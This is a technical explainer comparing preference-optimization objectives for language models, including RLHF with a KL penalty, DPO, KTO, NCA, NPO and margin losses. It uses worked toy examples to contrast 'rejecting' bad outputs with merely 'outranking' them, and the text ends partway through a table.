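# Rejecting versus outranking as goals of preference optimization

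## Two things preference training can aim for

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments that one response is better than another. A person, or a second model in their place, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training adjusts the language model to fit many thousands of these choices. This suits open-ended questions with many acceptable answers, because a rater can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists preference optimization as one of three kinds of training that follow the initial training on raw text, along with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

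A developer who trains a model on preferences between responses may want either of two results. "Rejecting" means making every non-preferred response improbable, so that the model almost always produces preferred ones. "Outranking" means making the preferred response more probable than the dispreferred one, whatever the two probabilities are. These names are used here for convenience and are not established terms.

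Most papers instead use the terms absolute and relative likelihood. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the distinction to explain why preferred responses often lose probability under direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. They attribute the drop to a loss that adjusts only relative likelihood. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, give much the same explanation. These terms don't correspond exactly to rejecting and outranking, since a method can protect the absolute likelihood of a good response without eliminating every bad one. Many papers also call the two responses in a pair "chosen" and "rejected", but "rejected" there means only that the response lost one comparison, and training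 may leave it quite probable.

### How a language model spreads its probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentials are always positive, so every token gets some probability, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the last logit is lowered to −2, its probability falls to 0.013, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.721 and 0.265 even though their logits have not changed.

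The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the related point that a model may give every sequence a nonzero probability and still make some of them astronomically unlikely. Even an excellent long answer is improbable, because probability is spread across all its possible rewordings. The word "improbable" is therefore more useful for describing a whole class of responses, such as all the harmful answers to a given prompt, than a single long text.

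Across all complete responses to a prompt, the probabilities again sum to one. Whatever one response loses, others gain. A toy case with only five possible outputs makes the bookkeeping visible:

| Output | Quality | Label | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | preferred | 0.30 |
| B | good, equal to A | none | 0.25 |
| C | bad | dispreferred | 0.20 |
| D | bad | none | 0.15 |
| E | bad | none | 0.10 |

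There is one labelled pair, A over C. Suppose training eliminates C and keeps the other four outputs in the same proportions to one another. A rises to 0.375 and B to about 0.31, but the unlabelled bad outputs rise too, D to about 0.19 and E to 0.125. Bad outputs as a whole still fall, from 0.45 of the total to 0.31.

### From pairs to a reward

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of each answer, token by token. According to Lambert, fine-tuning gives the model one text to reproduce, while preference training works on whole responses and carries information about what is better and what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they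 prefer.

To turn those marks into a quantity that training can maximize, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

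Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers fit it by minimizing −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, dispreferred)) over the labelled pairs, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the dispreferred one's.

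That loss doesn't fix the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 5 and 3 fit a pair exactly as well as −5 and −7. Zhao proves that adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and warns against reading a raw reward as a measure of how good a response is.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Maximizing reward alone is a poor goal, however. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one response has the highest reward, the model that maximizes reward writes only that response. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling does not solve the problem.

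RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a fixed model that is usually the starting point of training:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model producing the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity when maximizing reward alone might lead the model to a single high-reward answer.

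This objective has an exact solution, on which much of the theory of preference training rests:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so the probabilities add up to one. Combining the terms under one logarithm turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

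For any two responses, the formula multiplies their odds under the reference model by exp(reward difference / β). The optimum therefore doesn't guarantee either goal of preference training. If the reference model makes a bad response ten times as probable as the preferred one, a reward lead of 1 with β = 1 raises the preferred response's odds to only 0.27 to 1, so the bad response is still more probable. The optimum also gives a nonzero probability to every response that had one under the reference model.

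In the five-output example, suppose A and B have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.42 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.08 for D and 0.05 for E. At β = 0.25, they are 0.54 for A, 0.45 for B and a total of about 0.015 for the three bad outputs.

### The goals as conditions on a distribution

Outranking requires the preferred response in a labelled pair to have a higher probability than the dispreferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use nearly this condition, with ties allowed, to define ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a model orders correctly. Some training losses compare another score instead of the raw probability, but the condition still constrains only the order of the two scores, not their values.

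Rejecting comes in two forms. Strict rejecting gives the preferred response a probability of 1 and everything else 0, including alternatives that are just as good. Filtering gives 0 to the unacceptable outputs only, and keeps the relative probabilities of the acceptable ones as they were. Korbak and colleagues offer the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise free to talk as before. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result the filtered model and writes it as the reference model conditioned on acceptability:

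q(y) = π_ref(y) / (total π_ref of acceptable outputs) if y is acceptable, and 0 otherwise

One can sample from this distribution without any training by discarding each unacceptable output and drawing again. With the example's starting probabilities, this takes 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, draws on average. It requires a way to recognise unacceptable outputs. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses exactly this distribution as the training target for a model that writes formal proofs. The target excludes incorrect proofs and keeps correct ones in their original proportions.

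Applied to the five outputs, the definitions give these distributions, with one further column for a very bad model that satisfies outranking all the same:

| Output | Start (outranks) | Bad model (outranks) | Filtering | Strict rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.545 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.455 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
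| Total on bad outputs | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Outranking holds before training, since 0.30 exceeds 0.20, even though the model produces a bad output 45% of the time. It also holds for the bad model, which writes D 90% of the time. A model can therefore rank the labelled pair correctly and still produce bad outputs at almost any rate.

Filtering and strict rejecting both put A above C in this example, but rejecting is not always a stronger form of outranking. If labellers prefer B to A for its style, outranking requires B to overtake A, while filtering keeps A at 0.545 and B at 0.455 because both are acceptable. Under the original label, strict rejecting removes B, which filtering keeps. B is as good as A and is removed only because it is not the response that won a comparison.

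Expected reward can't distinguish the two forms of rejecting, since both score the maximum of 1 when each good output earns 1 and each bad one earns 0. They differ in their KL penalty because the divergence from the starting distribution is 0.60 for filtering and 1.20 for strict rejecting. Dymetman shows that the filtered model is always the closest to the reference among all distributions confined to acceptable outputs, and that the KL-regularized optimum approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero.

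That result depends on the tie between A and B. If the reward model makes a small error and gives B a reward of 0.9, the same formula approaches strict rejecting instead as β falls. At β = 0.1, A has probability 0.77 and B has 0.23, and by β = 0.01, A has more than 0.9999. Differences in reward that no labeller intended can therefore determine which form of rejecting a low β approximates.

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice a model can only approximate either form of rejecting. How closely it approximates filtering depends on how little probability the bad outputs retain and how well the good ones keep their proportions. In a small example from Dymetman, one candidate model does better on the first measure and another does better on the second. Three of five outputs are valid, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate puts 0.93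 of its probability on valid outputs and keeps their proportions exactly. The other puts 0.98 on valid outputs, including 0.88 on a single one. The first is far closer to the filtered model in total variation (0.07 against 0.54), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. When β is small enough, the KL-regularized objective still ranks the second candidate higher, because it produces fewer invalid outputs.

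Strict rejecting has some merit where only one output is wanted. Korbak and colleagues grant that in translation or summarization a user may care only about the single best text. They add that a full distribution is still useful there because it shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

### What a pairwise label leaves out

Both forms of rejecting require information about which outputs are good, which a pairwise label does not provide. If the label records that A beat C, both could still be excellent or both terrible, and the label gives no information about B, D or E.

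In preference data that developers use, the preferred response is often unsafe and the dispreferred response is often safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge every response in two public preference datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where the label marks the safer of two responses, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. One of them answered a question about concealing a license plate to get free gas by suggesting the trunk as a hiding place. In HH-RLHF, where the label often tracks helpfulness, 87.2% of the dispreferred responses were safe. In one pair, the dispreferred response refused to give out a senator's home address, and the preferred response began with "Sure". Of 92,840 pairs, only 11.8% had a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one.

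The exact percentages depend on the judge, though probably not by much. In a separate check on 200 model responses, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses labeled as safe.

If the label in the example had been D over E, two bad outputs, outranking would already hold, with D at 0.15 and E at 0.10. Strict rejecting would produce a model that always writes D. Filtering would remove both outputs, but the label alone doesn't provide enough information to do that.

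A milder problem is that a preferred response can be worse than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which even the preferred responses came from models weaker than the ones they were training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate the preferred responses, lowered its average to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

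In a second experiment, they used a cruder measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model, a smaller Llama, averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training the model to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs indicated that more headings were better, but not how many to produce. Strict rejecting would have aimed for the three-heading response itself, and so for a model worse than the starting one by that measure. Outranking avoided that decline but pushed the number of headings far beyond anything in the data.

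Developers who want more than a ranking have to collect the missing information separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure in which crowdworkers first label the safety of each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes building absolute quality into the pairs. For harmful prompts, the preferred response must be safe and the dispreferred one unsafe; for harmless prompts, the dispreferred response is a needless refusal. Either method would establish that A is good and C is bad, but would leave B, D and E unlabeled.

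## Objectives that push down every other output

### Raising the likelihood of one response

The most direct way to make a preferred response probable is to minimize its negative log-likelihood, −log π(y | x), which is also the loss that developers use in supervised fine-tuning. The loss contains no term for any other response. Probabilities sum to one, however, so the preferred response can gain only if others lose. The gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes, determines who loses most. If A is the preferred output, the gradient for logit j is

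πⱼ − 1 if j is A, and πⱼ otherwise

Training subtracts a multiple of the gradient, the step size, from the logits. A's logit therefore rises by an amount proportional to 1 − π_A, and every other logit falls in proportion to that output's own probability. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the gradient as the difference between the model's current distribution and a target that puts everything on the labelled answer. One step of size 1 in the five-output example gives these results:

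| Output | Start | Change in logit | After one step | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.511 | +70% |
| B (equally good) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.165 | −34% |
| C (bad) | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.139 | −31% |
| D (bad) | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.109 | −27% |
| E (bad) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.077 | −23% |

Although B is as good as A, it loses the most probability because it was the most probable alternative. The calculation does not include quality. Further steps on the same example move the model towards strict rejecting.

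B loses probability only because no training example contains it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, give the standard proof that minimizing negative log-likelihood over a dataset is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ model). If half the examples for a prompt showed A and half showed B, the model that minimized this loss would give each a probability of 0.5. Preference datasets usually contain only one or a few preferred responses per prompt, so they omit nearly all the other good responses.

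A real network also can't move each logit independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that training on a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar. They describe the same effect in language models, where training on one response slightly raises the probability of similar ones. A paraphrase of A may therefore gain probability, even though the loss would lower it if each logit moved independently.

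The side effects can extend beyond the training prompts. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open instruction-following model, on only the preferred responses from a safety dataset. Its harmfulness score fell from 1.36 to −0.35, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 38.6 to 33.2.

### Maximizing reward with no penalty

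If every output has a reward, training can raise the average reward J = Σ πⱼrⱼ directly. The gradient of J with respect to logit j is

πⱼ(rⱼ − J)

An output's logit goes up if its reward is above the model's current average and down if its reward is below it. That average rises as the model improves. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B has 0.9 and the others have 0, and the average starts at 0.525. Training at first raises the logits of both A and B. Once the average passes 0.9, training lowers B's logit, and the optimum puts all the probability on A, however small its lead over B.

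When several outputs tie for the highest reward, as they do with a binary reward of 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest, filtering and strict rejecting score equally well, and so does any other split of the probability between A and B. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy because the objective has infinitely many optima and provides no basis for choosing among them. This matters in practice because some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, which they considered too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

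The objective has the same value at all of these optima, so the training procedure determines which one is reached. The gradient raises A's logit by 0.135 and B's by 0.1125, because A started out more probable. One step of size 1 increases the ratio of A's probability to B's from 1.20 to 1.23. Let w = exp(z) be each output's weight before the softmax normalizes it, with initial weights equal to the probabilities in the table. With very small steps, 1/w_B − 1/w_A stays at its initial value of 0.667. B's weight can therefore never exceed 1.5, while A's grows without limit, so B's probability eventually goes to zero. Exact gradient ascent therefore leads to strict rejecting even though A and B have the same reward.

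That calculation assumes exact gradients and independent logits. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, and Huang and colleagues show that sampling noise alone can narrow the distribution. They consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response. The average update is zero because no response is better than another. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and its expected value still falls if entropy is concave along the possible updates. Their experiments showed the same decline when every response had a reward of −1.

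### Singling out the filtered model

A developer who wants a definite answer needs a second criterion, such as closeness to the reference model. That criterion picks out the filtered model, and the reason is short. Let Z be the reference model's total probability on acceptable outputs, 0.55 in the example. For acceptable outputs, the filtered model q* equals π_ref / Z. For any distribution q confined to those outputs,

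KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ q*) + log(1 / Z)

The last term is the same for every such q, and KL(q ‖ q*) is zero only when q is q*.

A KL penalty with a small β approximates the filtered model, as the previous section described, but β itself is hard to interpret. Dymetman suggests that developers instead choose the share μ of outputs that should be acceptable, and calculates the matching β:

1/β = log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z) / Z)

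The five-output example needs β = 0.50 to make 90% of outputs acceptable. A reference model that starts at 10% acceptable outputs needs β = 0.23, and one that starts at 90% needs no training. The target amount of filtering can therefore differ greatly between two experiments with the same β.

The formula assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution, but often it can't. Dymetman built an example with three tokens and sequences of length three, where a sequence is acceptable if its first and last tokens match. The model being trained chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not use the first token when choosing the third, but it could repeat a single token. At β = 0.2, the best model found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six acceptable sequences,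 which got almost no probability from the trained model.

The restricted model's total variation distance from the filtered model settled near 0.67, even though Dymetman found a model of the same kind with a distance of about 0.37. A low β again favours acceptability over variety, and a model can easily gain acceptability by memorizing one acceptable output. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for larger models, not a theorem.

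One remedy is to train directly towards the filtered model, q*. The divergence that reinforcement learning uses, KL(π ‖ q*), is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an unacceptable output, and a softmax always does. Developers can instead minimize the forward divergence, KL(q* ‖ π), by sampling responses from the reference model, discarding the unacceptable ones and minimizing negative log-likelihood on the rest. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and its optimum is the filtered model. The same loss would eliminate B if A were the only example, but it preserves B when the examples are all the acceptable samples.

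The forward divergence has the opposite weakness. It heavily penalizes a model that misses part of the target, but is more tolerant of probability left on bad outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a family of divergences with a setting α, where α near 0 gives the forward KL and α near 1 the reverse. Up to a constant factor, and with a cap on large values, each sampled output earns

(q*(y) / π(y))^(1 − α) − 1

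Suppose training has left A at 0.80, B at 0.10 and C at 0.10. At α = 0.5, the reward is −0.17 for A, 1.13 for B and −1 for C. B's reward is the highest because B is furthest below its target share. As α approaches 1, the rewards for A and B both approach 0 and C's stays at −1, so the formula again becomes a binary reward that doesn't distinguish A from B.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs, training on about 10,000 problems and testing on 200 others. An α of 0.25 gave the best chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, and values near 1 roughly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt. The evidence comes from one task and one base model, and training was unstable at low α without the cap. They also acknowledge that weaker adherence to the verifier carries little risk in theorem proving but could be more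 worrying when developers are trying to enforce rules of behaviour.

Huang and colleagues keep reinforcement learning but change its penalty. An ordinary KL penalty discourages the model from becoming more accurate, since the perfectly filtered distribution in the example is 0.60 away from the reference. Their conditional KL penalty compares only the model's and the reference's distributions over correct answers. This penalty is zero for filtering and 0.61 for putting all the probability on A. In practice, they measure how much each correct response has gained relative to the reference model and penalize its deviation from the average gain, with no penalty on incorrect responses.

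A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems with each penalty. When the two penalties preserved the mix of correct answers about equally well, the model consistently reached higher accuracy with the conditional one. The conditional penalty's protection was still imperfect, because an update on one response also affects others through the shared parameters.

### Scoring responses one at a time

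All the methods for filtering need a way to judge whatever the model writes. Other losses work from a fixed dataset and assign each labelled response its own target, relative to the reference model. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, need only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. They define s = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) and maximize

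λ_D · σ(β(s − s₀)) for desirable responses, and λ_U · σ(β(s₀ − s)) for undesirable ones

The reference point s₀ is an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from the reference model, KL(π ‖ π_ref). KTO thus raises desirable responses and lowers undesirable ones relative to that general movement. The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of desirable and undesirable responses, respectively.

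KTO directly lowers only the responses labeled undesirable. Its effect on other responses depends on how it weights desirable and undesirable examples. In the five-output example, suppose A is desirable and C is undesirable. On the first step, raising A's log-probability would lower the other logits in proportion to their outputs' probabilities, and lowering C's would raise the other logits in the same proportion. With equal weights, these effects cancel, so A's logit rises, C's falls, and those of B, D and E don't change. If λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, is larger, the logits of B, D and E all fall, and B's falls most. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, though they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

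The push also fades, because the gradient contains the factor σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.007 once β(s − s₀) reaches 5 or −5. KTO therefore makes an undesirable response much less probable than before without continuing to push it towards zero. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the version for a binary classifier, which is similar to the usual cross-entropy loss but gives less weight to confident examples. The fading is useful when a response that is very unlikely under the model has been mislabelled, since the example then has little effect on training. Difficult examples with correct labels may also have little effect.

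Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same preference data, once with KTO and once with DPO. KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and DPO scored 40.0. When they kept only one response from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0. To train KTO on pairs, they had to treat every preferred response as desirable and every dispreferred one as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. In safety data where most of the preferred responses are unsafe, this assumption would train the model to produce unsafe responses.

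Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) sets a more definite target. Chen and colleagues, whose account of absolute and relative likelihood appeared earlier, derive it from a guessing game. Given a single response, the task is to tell whether it came from the ideal model or from the reference model. With t = β log(π / π_ref), the loss for a labelled pair is

−log σ(t_pref) − ½ log σ(−t_pref) − ½ log σ(−t_dis)

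The first term raises the preferred response's probability and the second lowers it. They balance when σ(t_pref) is 2/3, or t_pref = log 2. With β = 1, the preferred response then has exactly twice its reference probability, so A's target is 0.60. The third term pushes C's probability towards zero, more weakly as C becomes less probable. At the optimum, B, D and E share the remaining 0.40, and the loss is the same whether B or D receives all of it.

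Rating more responses can partly fill that gap. At the start of training, the rated version of NCA moves each response up or down according to its share of the exponentiated rewards minus an equal share. With four responses, two equally good and two much worse, this difference is about ½ − ¼ for each good response, so both move up, while the other two move down. B would therefore move up with A, as long as someone had rated it.

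Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on pairs of answers to reasoning problems. The larger model averaged 56.3 on eight benchmarks before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. The smaller model averaged 24.5 before, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. The researchers suggest that NCA helps most when the preferred response is a correct answer that the model should stay close to, and that DPO may suit open-ended tasks such as summarization, where the label only indicates which response is better.

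### Training only on bad examples

Developers sometimes have only examples of what a model should avoid. The crudest approach is gradient ascent on the usual loss, which lowers log π(y | x) for each bad response. If response C is bad, each step of size 1 lowers its logit by 1 − π_C and raises every other logit by that output's own probability. The downward push on C's logit grows as π_C approaches 0, and it never stops. Most of the probability that C loses goes to whichever output was already most likely. A later section explains this squeezing effect.

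Unlikelihood training is gentler. It minimizes −log(1 − p) for a token with probability p, and lowers that token's logit by p at each step. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, uses the loss

(2 / β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

This is the DPO loss without its preferred response, apart from a constant factor. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight, 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less probable. With β = 1, the three losses lower C's logit by these amounts per step:

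| Loss | When C has probability 0.20 | When C has probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.80 | 0.09 |

NPO's updates start out as large as those of gradient ascent and then shrink. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

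Experiments tested the difference on unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain training data. The data described 200 fictitious authors. When Llama 2 had to forget 1% of them, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. In longer runs on larger portions, it made the model produce gibberish. When the model had to forget 10%, only negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with a likelihood loss on the data to keep achieved successful forgetting and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

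That second loss was important because NPO does not specify what the model should write instead. Increasing the second loss's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, perhaps because it preserved fluent sentence patterns while NPO removed the facts. The model then answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent, similarly phrased sentences that were false. That is acceptable for unlearning, but in the five-output example it would correspond to replacing C with D or E, which are also bad.

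Duan and colleagues address the same gap with distributional dispreference optimization. They do not train on human-preferred responses because they found many of them toxic. Instead, the loss contrasts each response labelled bad with several responses the model wrote itself. It lowers the log-probability of the bad response and raises the average log-probability of the model's own responses.

Raising the log-probability of the model's own samples changes each output's logit, on average, in proportion to the output's probability when the samples were drawn minus its probability now. If the samples come from the current model, the two probabilities are equal and the average change is zero. If the model has drifted since then, the term pulls it back towards the distribution that produced the samples. With C as the bad example, the method would lower C and tend to preserve the old proportions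 among A, B, D and E, including the two unlabelled bad outputs. To make harmful samples rarer, Duan and colleagues add moral instructions to the prompts when sampling, and averaging over several samples limits the effect of any that remain. They report that the method's responses were less harmful and more informative than those of ten other methods.

### All the wrong answers or only the strongest

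Energy-based learning, a general framework for models that score possible outputs, offers a way to compare these losses with the pairwise ones. It assigns each output an energy, with low energies for outputs that fit the input well. In a language model, the negative logit can serve as the energy. The negative log-likelihood of the correct output then becomes

E_correct + log Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ)

Minimizing it lowers the correct output's energy and raises all the others, each in proportion to its probability. A margin loss instead compares the correct output with its strongest competitor, the wrong output with the lowest energy:

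max(0, m + E_correct − E_strongest)

A margin loss acts only on the correct output and its strongest competitor, and stops once the gap between their logits reaches m, but it can still push down a good alternative. Suppose A is the correct output, everything else counts as wrong, and B is the strongest competitor. With m = 1, a single step of size 1 raises A's logit by 1 and lowers B's by 1, leaving the logits of C, D and E unchanged. B's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.07, a much larger drop than under negative log-likelihood, and the loss is then zero. To protect B, the developer would have to exclude it from the competitors, which again requires knowing that it is good.

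Finding the strongest competitor is also impractical when the outputs are all possible texts. Preference methods can use the dispreferred response in the pair instead. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe one such method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which combines a margin loss on the pair with an ordinary language-modelling loss. Its margin term is

max(0, δ − log(π(preferred | x) / π(dispreferred | x)))

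The dispreferred response need not be the strongest competitor, so a more probable bad response outside the pair may escape the margin term entirely.

Even finding the strongest competitor and training against it would not guarantee that the model rejects wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.10 and each of 90 wrong answers has 0.01. The correct answer's log-probability exceeds each wrong answer's by log 10, or about 2.3, so a margin loss with m = 1 is zero even though the model is wrong 90% of the time. The negative log-likelihood is also 2.3, and its gradient still lowers the probability of all 90 wrong answers.

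## Objectives that only ask for the right order

A pairwise loss leaves out those 90 wrong answers because it includes only the two responses that a labeller compared. DPO is the best-known pairwise loss, and most of the others are variations on it.

### From the regularized optimum to a loss on pairs

DPO begins with the KL-regularized objective of RLHF, whose optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y) / β) and divides by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues solve that formula for the reward:

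r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels. The probability that a labeller prefers the first response is then σ(m), where m is the margin:

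m = β log(π(preferred | x) / π_ref(preferred | x)) − β log(π(dispreferred | x) / π_ref(dispreferred | x))

Each of the two terms is a response's implicit reward. DPO replaces the unknown optimum with the model being trained and minimizes −log σ(m) over the labelled pairs. Training requires only a fixed dataset and the log-probabilities from two models, with no reward model or new samples.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 for every pair and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. This holds even in the five-output example, where A already has a probability of 0.30 and C only 0.20. The margin measures only what training has changed, so an order already in the reference model does not lower the loss.

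The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(preferred | x) − ∇ log π(dispreferred | x)]

The bracket raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the wrong preference. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order by a large margin, and it shrinks as the margin m grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

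If the logits could move independently, one step of size 1 with β = 1 would raise A's logit by 0.5, lower C's by 0.5 and leave the others unchanged. A's probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.44, and C's would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. B's would fall only from 0.25 to 0.22, because A takes a larger share of the total. The same step on A's negative log-likelihood lowered B's probability to 0.165.

DPO therefore pursues outranking, measured relative to the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define "contextual preference accuracy" as how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's is higher than under the reference model. They show that a low loss guarantees a high accuracy. For instance, if the loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the accuracy is within 0.2 of the best possible.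 A model can score perfectly on this measure and still give the dispreferred response the higher probability, and both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

### One ratio, many distributions

The margin depends on the model in training only through log π(preferred | x) − log π(dispreferred | x). Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves this difference unchanged, so making both responses five times less probable does not change the loss. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. The weight σ(−m) is also unchanged by such a shift. Once the gap is wide, the gradient vanishes whatever the two probabilities are, so nothing in the loss restores a preferred response that has become improbable during training.

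What the loss does determine is a ratio. Suppose a share α of raters prefers the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is then log(α / (1 − α)), and substituting it into the regularized optimum gives

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues, in their work on preference rankings, use this formula to calculate what perfect training would achieve. If 75% of raters prefer A to C and β = 1, the odds of A to C must triple, from 1.5 to 4.5. Very different models meet that condition:

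| Output | Start | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, preferred) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| B (good, unlabelled) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
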